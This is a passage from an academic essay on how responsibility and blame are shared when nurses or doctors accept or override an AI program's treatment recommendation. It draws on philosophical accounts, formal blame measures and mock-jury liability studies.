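Both nurses meet the causal condition for the decision. One gives the medicine, and the other withholds a treatment that they could have given. The recommendation had no effect until the nurse accepted it, so it is false that the program decided. A nurse may not meet the condition for the outcome, though. If the patient would have got worse even with the medicine, the nurse who withheld it did not cause the decline.

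*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) explains the condition of understanding using the idea that one action can have several descriptions. If flipping a switch turns on the light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour, the person who flipped it is responsible for turning on the light but not directly responsible for electrocuting the neighbour. People are directly responsible for an action under a description only if they were in a position to know that the description fitted.

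A nurse who accepts the recommendation knows that they are withholding medicine, but may not know that they are leaving a delirious patient untreated. Their ignorance may excuse them if the patient spoke clearly and the delirium was recorded only in last night's notes, which the nurse could not access. If the patient called the nurse a burglar, the nurse was in a position to recognize the delirium, whatever the screen showed. Failing to look is also a weak excuse, because a person can be indirectly responsible for harm if they are at fault for their own ignorance.

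A nurse who overrides the recommendation may also lack relevant facts. They know that they are giving medicine to a patient who refuses it, but they may not know that the patient has calmly refused it for years, because nobody rang the daughter. Overriding usually takes more thought than accepting, so a nurse who overrides will often understand the choice better, provided they have the right facts.

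Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, also requires that a person can freely choose among suitable alternatives. The nurse can come back at two o'clock, an alternative the program does not list. But if an override needs a signature from a supervisor who has gone home, the nurse may have only one real option. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, warn against such "pseudo-choices". People in their simulated drone task felt less responsible only when the program left them a single action to select.

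Some philosophers doubt that responsibility requires alternatives. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided, provided they did it for their own reasons. Suppose a nurse respects the refusal out of conviction, unaware that the medicine cupboard has jammed shut. The nurse could not have given the medicine, but the decision was still the nurse's own. Another nurse who wanted to give it but found the cupboard jammed would not be responsible in the same way, although neither patient received the medicine. On this view, a hospital needs to know why the nurse acted as well as which options the nurse had.

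### Whether machines leave a gap

Matthias argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He started with ordinary devices, where the operator learns from a manual what the device will do and so takes over control of it from the manufacturer. If a candle burns a house down during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

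A machine that goes on learning after its sale makes it harder to hold its manufacturer or operator responsible. Matthias imagined an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, and the operator had no control over it. Since it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control, Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible. He called this a responsibility gap, and he thought society would not give up such machines to avoid it.

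Matthias's argument hardly applies to Baldi and colleagues' refused-medicine program. He wrote that people can inspect and correct the knowledge in a system built from explicit symbols. This program has a handful of written rules and does not learn on the ward. Anyone who read the rules could have noticed that the patient's confusion had no effect on the weight of the refusal. A responsibility gap is more plausible for the parts that supply the program's inputs, such as a robot that rates a patient's mental condition from facial expressions, or for a language model that writes the arguments.

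Matthias also rejected having an expert check every output, because a hospital that had the expert wouldn't need the machine. That argument holds for his example of a cancer detector in a rural area with no pathologist, but not for an advisor meant to help a nurse who is there anyway. His more general point, that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, still partly applies. The nurse can judge the refusal at the bedside but may have no way to check the risk figure.

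Even for learning machines, the inference from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible" is too quick. A driver who speeds through a village can't predict whom the car will hit, but is responsible for taking the risk. Likewise, a manufacturer may know that an elevator will sometimes strand people without knowing when. Matthias allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He treated this as a separate question, but it may be the one that matters most to the person who is stranded.

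When everyone has taken reasonable care, it may sometimes be correct to blame nobody. Matthias gave the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a long delay and in a sandstorm, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

Baum and colleagues think it is unsatisfactory to say that no one is responsible when a machine wrongs someone. In their main example, a hiring system ranks an applicant called April last because she is a Black woman. They compare her with Berta, a victim of a natural disaster. If no one is responsible for the ranking, April has no one to blame, just like Berta, even though many people helped build and use the system that harmed her. They think April should be able to resent someone for it and demand an apology. They also argue that people decide more carefully when they expect to be blamed for bad decisions.

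One reply is that people in the chain remain answerable, meaning that others can ask them for their reasons for what they did. The expert can explain why no rule mentions capacity, and the hospital can explain why it bought the program. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help but think that April deserves more than explanations. They also doubt that the people behind a system will usually be to blame. So many people contribute that the one at fault can be hard to find or may not exist. Some errors are unforeseeable, and even the best system anyone could build may treat a few people unjustly without its developers having done anything wrong.

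These doubts carry less weight in the case of the refused medicine. The missing rule about capacity was foreseeable, and only a few people wrote and approved the rules. If an injustice could not have been foreseen or avoided, finding someone to blame would probably not give April justice. She would still have good claims to an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation, none of which requires finding someone to blame.

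### Blame for the nearest person

Baum and colleagues' solution is to have a person make the final decision, which provides what they call an "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for direct responsibility. But the easiest candidate to find may not deserve the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

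One of her cases involves an override. In 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, maintenance work accidentally cut off cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. Someone had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the cooling water level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the core melted.

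The override made the accident much worse, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she objects to ending the explanation there. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and told workers to cut corners on testing, and designers had built a control room that hid the state of the reactor. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, even though the failures in design and management were human failures too.

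Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so a handover that bewilders the pilots counts as their failure.

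Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed certain commands quickly, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault and that investigators had found its source before the public heard about it. A few famous accidents can't show how often crumple zones occur, but the comparison suggests that operators are most at risk when the harm is sudden and public and they appear to have had a choice.

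A nurse at the bedside fits that description. If the patient dies after the nurse withholds the medicine, people will ask why the nurse obeyed a program that only "slightly" recommended it. If the patient chokes while the nurse forces the medicine down, they will ask why the nurse ignored the program. Both questions are fair, but only if people also ask who left capacity out of the rules or why one nurse had thirty patients.

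### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons led to demands that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to explain what such control requires. Being present is not enough, because a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on has too little information and too few options. Even a person who acts deliberately and affects the result may lack control if they can't respond properly under pressure or don't understand what the machine can do.

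"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" proposes two necessary conditions for such control, based on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the result can always be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

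A hospital could test tracking by changing one fact at a time. Suppose it respects refusals because patients should make decisions they understand. If a lucid patient becomes delirious, a program that tracked this reason would give the refusal less weight. Baldi and colleagues' program leaves the weight at 9, so it fails the test. If a nurse always checked capacity, the nurse and program together might pass, but the hospital could claim this only if nurses had the time and training to check.

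Tracing is easier to satisfy on paper. The hospital can trace every result to a person by logging the name of the nurse who pressed "accept", but this could also create a moral crumple zone. Logging the name shows that the nurse had control only if the nurse understood what the program could and couldn't do. It would be better to trace each part of the result separately, the rules to the expert and the risk figure to whoever tested the system that produced it.

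Tracking also requires deciding whose reasons the program should respond to. The hospital may want fewer complaints, the expert may put autonomy first, and the nurse may want the patient to get better. A program can track the hospital's reasons perfectly while the nurse, who has to act on the advice, rejects them. An override may then reflect disagreement among the people in charge of the program rather than a loss of control over it.

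### Why a person may need the machine's reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that a person in the loop often can't be responsible for a decision without knowing why the machine recommended it. Suppose a manager called Herbert rejects April because an accredited hiring system recommended it, and he has good grounds to think the system is fair. He knows that he is rejecting her but has no way to know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change this. Even if the system never used her race directly, Herbert might become suspicious on learning that it relied on her college, hobbies and postcode.

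Baum and colleagues' second argument concerns cases where the person and the system disagree. Herbert has read the applications and put April in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons. The system leaves her out. The omission may reflect bias, or it may reflect a pattern in the data that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so they argue that either choice would be arbitrary. He can't guide his decision by his aim of finding the best candidate, so he isn't directly responsible for it.

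They conclude that unexplained advice is useless when the person already agrees with it and undermines responsibility when the person doesn't.

Both halves of this conclusion seem too strong. Agreement can be useful, because reaching the same answer independently is some evidence that the answer is right. And a person who can't resolve a disagreement can still be responsible for how they act under uncertainty. Herbert knows that such systems may have hidden biases, and he could interview April, ask a colleague or delay. If he follows the ranking without doing any of these, he is responsible for taking an avoidable risk of discriminating, even if he is not responsible for discriminating.

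A person's decision to follow the system is also not arbitrary if the system has usually been right when the two disagreed. Baum and colleagues concede this but reply that the person and the system may have equally good track records, or that nobody can easily tell which past choices were right. Their reply is especially strong in the case of the refused medicine, which has no agreed right answer.

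A more worrying objection is that explanations might make crumple zones worse. The condition requires only that people be in a position to know, so the hospital can say the nurse met it once a page of reasons has appeared on the screen, even if the nurse had forty seconds to read the page. Experiments have also found that explanations often fail to help people reject wrong advice. An explanation should therefore count towards a nurse's responsibility only if the nurse could realistically have read it, understood it and acted on it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that too much information can be counterproductive and say that a first explanation should give only the most relevant reasons.

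### What an argument graph adds

Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the considerations that led to the recommendation, their strengths and the role each one played. Explanations need this detail because people can disagree with a machine about the facts or about what the facts count for. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and as a reason against hiring her. Herbert, who is not very scrupulous, agrees that it cancels the value of the degree but thinks that a rich, well-connected family is a reason to hire her. The statement "without the bribe, the system would have recommended her" is true, but it doesn't show Herbert which of these roles he disputes.

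An argument graph can show the role each fact plays in the machine's recommendation. A nurse who sees just the verdict can only obey or reject it. With the graph, a nurse who knows the patient is confused can identify the exact disagreement, which is that the facts are correct but one of them should have weakened another.

For a neural network, someone may have to build a simpler model that imitates it and take the reasons from that model, so the reasons are approximate. It is also debatable whether such a system has reasons at all, though Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explaining outputs this way in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. Argument graphs largely avoid the problem, because the program calculates its result from the same arguments it displays.

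### Relying on someone else's moral judgement

A nurse might trust the program's recommendation to withhold the medicine without trying to understand the reasons for it. People often rely on others for facts in this way. Relying on a pharmacist for the correct dose seems sensible, but relying on someone else to tell you whether it is wrong to force medicine on a patient seems odd. The philosopher Sarah McGrath pointed out this contrast in 2009 and asked what explains it.

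Alison Hills gave an influential answer the same year. She granted that people might learn moral truths from others but argued that they should aim for moral understanding. This includes being able to explain why something is right or wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. In her example, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend, and simply believes the answer. Eleanor may be right, but she can't explain why, and if she acts on the belief, she isn't responding to what makes the act right.

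In the nurse's case, this affects praise more than blame. A nurse who respects a lucid patient's refusal only because the program recommends it has done the right thing but deserves little credit for respecting the patient. If the refusal was confused and the patient dies, the nurse can't escape blame by saying that the judgement was the program's, because the nurse chose to rely on it.

Other philosophers defend moral deference. David Enoch argued in 2014 that deferring to a person who is more likely to be right can reduce the risk of wronging someone. A nurse who knows they lose patience with people who refuse treatment might do well to defer to a calmer colleague at the end of a night shift, because what happens to the patient matters more than the nurse's moral development. This may be so even if the nurse doesn't understand all of the colleague's reasons.

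The defence depends on having reason to think the adviser is more reliable. The nurse may have watched the colleague handle difficult refusals for ten years. Nobody has a comparable record for a program that ranks a refusal of 9 above a risk of 7, and a good record of estimating risks doesn't show that it ranks them well against refusals. The nurse can therefore reasonably rely on a well-tested program to estimate the medical risk while refusing to defer to it on how much that risk matters. A graph lets the nurse separate these two judgments, which a single recommendation combines.

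Showing someone the reasons for a machine's recommendation doesn't guarantee that they understand them. A nurse can read "respect for autonomy" aloud to the family without being able to say why a delirious patient's refusal might count for less. Asking the nurse what change in the patient would alter the decision is a better test of understanding.

### When the nurse and the program disagree

In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program should ask another doctor for a second opinion. In a separate paper with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, they warned that such disagreements can shift the burden of proof onto the doctor, who then has to justify departing from the program.

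A rule that demands reasons only for overrides shifts the burden in this way. It makes accepting the advice safer for the nurse, though not necessarily for the patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing a justification adds 1 unit of trouble for the nurse, and that a bad result brings 10 units of blame after an override but only 4 after following the program. The nurse thinks the chance of a bad result is 30% if they follow the advice and 5% if they override it.

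| Who must write a reason | Nurse's expected cost of accepting | Nurse's expected cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Only a nurse who overrides | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 |
| Every nurse | 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 | 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 |

Under the first rule, a nurse who wanted only to avoid trouble would accept the advice, even though doing so made a bad result six times as likely. If a reason were required for accepting the advice as well as for rejecting it, the same nurse would reject it. Most nurses care about more than avoiding trouble, and with other figures the rule would not change the decision, but any pressure it adds is always towards accepting the advice.

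The best argument for the one-sided rule is that overriding an accurate program often does harm, so making overrides slightly harder may prevent careless ones. This argument assumes that the program is accurate, which nobody can establish for the moral part of its advice.

The case of the refused medicine also shows that the rule can require the wrong person to justify their decision. With Baldi and colleagues' other risk figure, the program recommends giving the medicine by 95 to 90. A nurse who accepts the patient's refusal must then write a justification for overriding the program, while a nurse who forces the patient to take the medicine need not write one. Forcing treatment on someone requires a reason whatever a program recommends. The duty to justify should depend mainly on what the nurse does to the patient, and only secondarily on whether the nurse followed the program's recommendation.

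A second opinion is fairer in one respect, because the disagreement triggers it before anyone has settled on an action. This works only if the nurse records a first judgement before seeing the advice, and the colleague should examine the patient before looking at the screen.

The rule has two drawbacks. It doesn't catch mistakes that the nurse and the program share, such as overlooking the patient's confusion. And in an ethical dispute, a colleague may add another opinion but no evidence. A second nurse is most useful for questions such as whether the patient understands the refusal. If both nurses agree on the facts but still differ about how much autonomy matters, they need someone who knows the patient's values or has authority over the hospital's policy. When there is no time for this, the nurse has to decide and explain afterwards.

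### What others still answer for after an override

When a nurse overrides the program, the outcome does not come from following its recommendation, but the developer may still have contributed to it in other ways. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode the automatic system partly because the control room misled them. A program can similarly cause a bad override by displaying a wrong figure, or by giving so much poor advice that nurses stop believing the good advice.

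| What contributed to a harmful override | Who should explain it | What the nurse should still explain |
|---|---|---|
| The screen showed a risk of 9 when the program had calculated 6 | The developer | Whether anything about the patient contradicted the 9 |
| The rules ignored confusion, so the nurse guessed how much to discount the refusal | The expert who wrote the rules and whoever approved them | How the nurse assessed the patient's understanding |
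| The nurse had thirty patients and no colleague to ask | The hospital | Whether the medicine could have waited |
| The nurse was irritated with the patient | The hospital, if it knew of earlier incidents | The decision as a whole |

More blame for one of these people need not mean less for the others. A nurse can be fully to blame for forcing medicine on a patient out of irritation, and the hospital can also be to blame for ignoring two earlier complaints about the nurse.

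Even if the nurse notices the confusion and corrects for it, and nobody is harmed, the rule is still missing and its omission has to be explained. Baum and colleagues observe that a person in the loop is well placed to notice a system malfunctioning, and that this can reveal a fault on the developers' part. Once the nurse has reported the omission, the expert and the hospital can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable. If they leave the rules unchanged and the next nurse misses the confusion, they will bear more of the blame than before.

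## Measuring responsibility and observing how people assign it

An expert who doesn't fix a reported fault in the rules bears more of the blame than before, but it is hard to say how much more. Some computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas that express a person's responsibility or blame as a number from 0 to 1. Other researchers have asked people to judge cases in which a professional accepted or rejected a machine's advice and harm followed.

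### Counting the changes that would have mattered

An action normally counts as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when there were more causes than necessary. If one candidate beats another by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped the winner. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on the person's action. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the election, so each voter scores 1/6. At 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. An action that isn't a cause scores 0.

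A simple model of the refused medicine has only two variables, the program's recommendation and the nurse's choice. Suppose the nurse does whatever the program recommends, and the patient goes without the medicine. The nurse could have given it, so the nurse scores 1. If the program had recommended giving it, this nurse would have done so, so the program also scores 1. Suppose instead that the nurse gives the medicine and would have done so whatever the program recommended. The nurse still scores 1, but the program scores 0, because a different recommendation would have changed nothing.

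These scores are not shares of a fixed total. If a rule about capacity would have reversed the recommendation, the expert who left it out also scores 1 when the nurse follows the program. A nurse therefore can't reduce their own score by citing the role of the program or the expert. The program's score measures only its causal contribution and doesn't make it appropriate to blame the program.

The same events can also produce different scores depending on how someone models them. Suppose the nurse examined the patient, decided to withhold the medicine, and then found that the program agreed. If the model treats the nurse's decision as fixed, the recommendation made no difference and the program scores 0. If the model also has a variable for whether the nurse decides alone or defers to the program, switching that variable is the one change needed to make the outcome depend on the recommendation,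 so the program scores 1/2.

Adding people who agree lowers everyone's score. If three nurses vote on whether to give the medicine, each nurse in the majority scores 1 when the result is 2–1 and 1/2 when it is 3–0. A hospital could therefore halve the scores by adding a colleague who always votes with the others, but that would be a poor reason to think anyone had less to explain.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) also objects that the score ignores how many ways a person could have made a difference. Suppose stopping a mistake required action by a nurse and at least one of two doctors. All three score 1/2, although the nurse was essential to both ways of stopping it. Shapley values, which take both ways into account, give the nurse 2/3 and each doctor 1/6.

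Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient will get much worse without the medicine but not with it. The nurse's blame for withholding it is then 0.3.

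Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what a doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor did know. If reading last night's notes would have raised the nurse's estimate to 60%, the blame on that basis is 0.6, even if the nurse never opened them. By design, neither score depends on what the person intended or whether a better option was available.

### How much another action would have helped

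Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what else they could have done. Let p(a) be the chance that action a leads to a bad outcome, and c(a) the cost of a to the person in effort, time, distress or danger. The blameworthiness of a compared with an alternative b is

[p(a) − p(b)] × [N − (c(b) − c(a))] / N.

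If b would have made the outcome more likely, the first bracket counts as 0. If b would have cost less, the cost difference counts as 0. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. A person's blameworthiness is the highest score across all alternatives. For example, if Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's inaction, but Bob's blame can still be close to 0.

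The table applies this to the nurse, with N = 10. All the chances and costs are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Nurse's action | Chance the patient gets much worse | Chance of forced medicine | Cost to the nurse | Blame for the decline | Blame for using force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the medicine | 30% | 0% | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Come back at two o'clock | 15% | 0% | 2 | 0.06 | 0 |
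| Force the medicine | 5% | 100% | 6 | 0 | 1 |

A nurse who accepts the recommendation and withholds the medicine could have lowered the chance of a decline by 25 percentage points by using force, but the high cost of force reduces the score to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Going back would have lowered the chance by only 15 points, but its cost is low, so it scores 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The nurse's blame therefore comes from not going back, an option that Baldi and colleagues' program doesn't include. If N were 100, the scores would be about 0.24 for using force and 0.15 for going back, and the nurse's blame would come from not using force. Whoever sets N therefore influences both what the nurse should have done and how bad it was not to do it.

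A nurse who overrides the recommendation by forcing the medicine is not to blame for a later decline, because both alternatives would have made a decline more likely. But the nurse is fully blameworthy for the use of force. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in the trolley problem, where someone who diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy for the one death. The formula scores one outcome at a time and gives no way to weigh a score of 0.12 for a decline against a score of 1 for forced treatment, so an overall verdict on the nurse requires a separate judgment about the two harms.

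The recommendation itself doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the inputs. A well-tested risk figure might reasonably change the nurse's estimate of p. A long form for overrides would raise the cost of overriding, and so lower the blame of a nurse who accepts bad advice. That seems fair to the nurse, but the hospital would still have to explain why it made the better choice harder.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the formula to use estimates other than the person's own. They give the example of a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings that came with it. In his case, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings.

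The same calculation applies to people who don't treat the patient directly. Suppose that nurses either give or withhold the medicine, and that they follow the program's recommendation 80% of the time. A rule about capacity that reversed the recommendation would lower this patient's chance of a decline from 25% to 10%. Writing the rule takes almost no effort, so the expert who omitted it has a blameworthiness of about 0.15, slightly more than the nurse who withheld the medicine. However, the rule would also raise the chance of forced medicine from 20% to 80%, so the expert can't avoid the dilemma either.

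Blame is harder to measure in groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. A fisherman who expected the others to overfish anyway has little blame, because holding back would hardly have helped, but the group could have prevented the collapse. A hospital would have the same problem if it fixed a faulty rule only after ten nurses had reported it. Each nurse could think that one report was pointless, and the fault would stay. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame with Chockler and Halpern's score, but leave the details to further research.

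On this account, intention is also part of moral responsibility. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently if their action had not affected that outcome. Suppose a nurse withholds the medicine, but would have gone back to persuade the patient if doing so took no time. That nurse intended to save time, even if the record gives a different reason.

Their formula for praise is meant to give more credit for a good act that costs more, up to a maximum of 1. As printed, however, it gives a score of at least 1 to any intended act that makes a good outcome more likely, as long as that act and every equally effective act cost more than doing nothing. With the figures in the table, coming back at two o'clock to prevent a decline would score about 1.17.

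### How much the person adds to the machine's output

Douer and Meyer, two industrial engineers, wanted a number that system designers could use. They objected that Chockler and Halpern's score is calculated for one known past event and leaves out chance, whereas a designer needs to know how much an operator will contribute on average. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they define the person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty in the final action that the machine's output does not explain.

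They measure uncertainty with entropy, written H. If an action has two possible values with chances q and 1 − q, then

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. It is 1 for an even split between two outcomes and 0 for a certain result. If Y is the program's recommendation and Z is the final action, the person's responsibility is H(Z | Y) / H(Z). The denominator is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the recommendation, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

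In an example with invented figures, a program recommends giving medicine to half of the patients who refuse it and withholding it from the other half. The nurses override 10% of each kind of recommendation at random. They still give the medicine half the time, so the entropy of their decisions, H(Z), is 1. Given the recommendation, they follow it 90% of the time, which leaves an entropy of about 0.47. The nurses' responsibility is therefore about 0.47.

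| Share of recommendations overridden | Nurses' responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 |

Overriding at random raises the score until nurses do it half the time, so a nurse who ignores the patient and tosses a coin gets the maximum. The score is 0 for a nurse who always does the opposite of what the program recommends, because the program still determines the action. It is also 0 for a careful nurse who examines every patient and happens to agree each time. If nurses overrode the program for exactly the 10% of patients who were delirious, and these patients were spread evenly over both recommendations, they would score 0.47, the same as nurses who overrode it for a random 10%. A hospital that set a target for this score would therefore be rewarding unpredictability.

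The score also depends on how often the program recommends each option. If it recommended withholding the medicine for 90% of patients, and nurses still overrode 10% of each type of recommendation at random, their score would rise to about 0.69 even though their behavior had not changed.

The measure is more useful as a warning. Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that identifies targets, with a person who must authorise each attack or can stop it. The person always has the final say, but their share of responsibility is often low because a sensible operator relies heavily on a machine that identifies targets well. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies that merely keep a human in the loop are misleading, and point out that the law may hold a person fully responsible for an outcome they barely influenced. If the score on a hospital ward is near 0, someone should likewise ask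 what the nurses' approval adds, though it might be low because the program is good, even if the nurses check everything.

The score averages over many cases, so it can't rate a single nurse for accepting or overriding the advice about a single patient. It also assumes that people know the relevant probabilities and that behaviour stays stable. The second assumption is doubtful if nurses gradually come to share a program's priorities. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model, presents the work as a proof of concept and an initial step.

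### How responsible overseers feel

Faas and colleagues measured how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

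A simulated AI system let one group choose from all six actions. For the other groups, it greyed out the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, a correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

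People with one selectable action felt significantly less responsible than people in each of the other groups. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six actions. The single-action group also felt that they had played less of a part in causing the crash and that they understood it less. They made better and faster decisions than the others, as expected when the AI system had already removed every wrong answer. Cutting the choices from six to four or two did not measurably improve decisions. People rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of cases.

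Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In the case of the refused medicine, this somewhat supports a screen that rules out force but lets the nurse choose between accepting the refusal and coming back later.

But the two groups may have had different crashes in mind when they answered, which could also explain the result. People with several options made more mistakes in the first nine videos, so many of them had probably already crashed the drone through a bad choice. People with a single option had usually seen only the final crash, which nobody could have prevented. Asking about the tenth video alone, or giving everyone the same history of crashes, would separate the effect of choice from the effect of past mistakes.

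The researchers acknowledge that the task had no real consequences, that the participants were not experts and that they asked only about the participant, the system and the developer, not the organisation that deployed the system. The summary reports that judgements of the AI system's responsibility did not change between groups, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. Above all, the study measured how responsible people felt, and a nurse can feel blameless when at fault or feel guilty about something nobody could have prevented.

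### How others judge a doctor who follows or rejects advice

Other people's judgements matter more to a nurse facing a complaint. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. Her doctor either followed the recommendation or chose the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, and a higher rating implied less liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding about a third of the people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks. They report similar results with everyone included.

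*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts often leave the decision to a jury.

| Doctor's response to the AI system | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
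|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In all four groups, rejecting advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor accepted it made little difference. Both papers conclude that people consider whether the treatment was standard and whether the AI system recommended it.

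Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the American result held up, but the effect was much weaker, with the penalty for rejecting standard advice falling from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept advice would grow as AI became more common in medicine. If anything, the replication is evidence against this, although the wording of the question had changed slightly.

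The design also favours accepting the advice. Every patient came to harm, so the recommendation was right whenever the doctor rejected it. People may have punished doctors for ignoring good advice rather than for overriding a machine. None of the stories includes a doctor who rejects bad advice and saves the patient, and in practice such doctors rarely end up in court.

Mock-jury studies of radiologists found a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. Bernstein warns of an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss an abnormality that an AI system detected. When both the radiologist and the AI system missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a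 third when participants also learned how often the AI system's negative results are wrong.

A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, tested whether the radiologist's procedure affects how people judge a missed finding. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with a suspected stroke. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the AI system flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist missed it, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and again after seeing the result. The mistake and the injury were the same in both, but nearly 75% of participants thought the single read fell short of the duty of care, compared with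 53% for the double read.

This gives nurses a practical reason to record their own judgement before seeing a recommendation. It also shows how an extra step could protect a professional without helping the patient, since the second reading in the story changed nothing. A hospital should want to know whether double reading catches more bleeds, which a mock-jury study can't measure.

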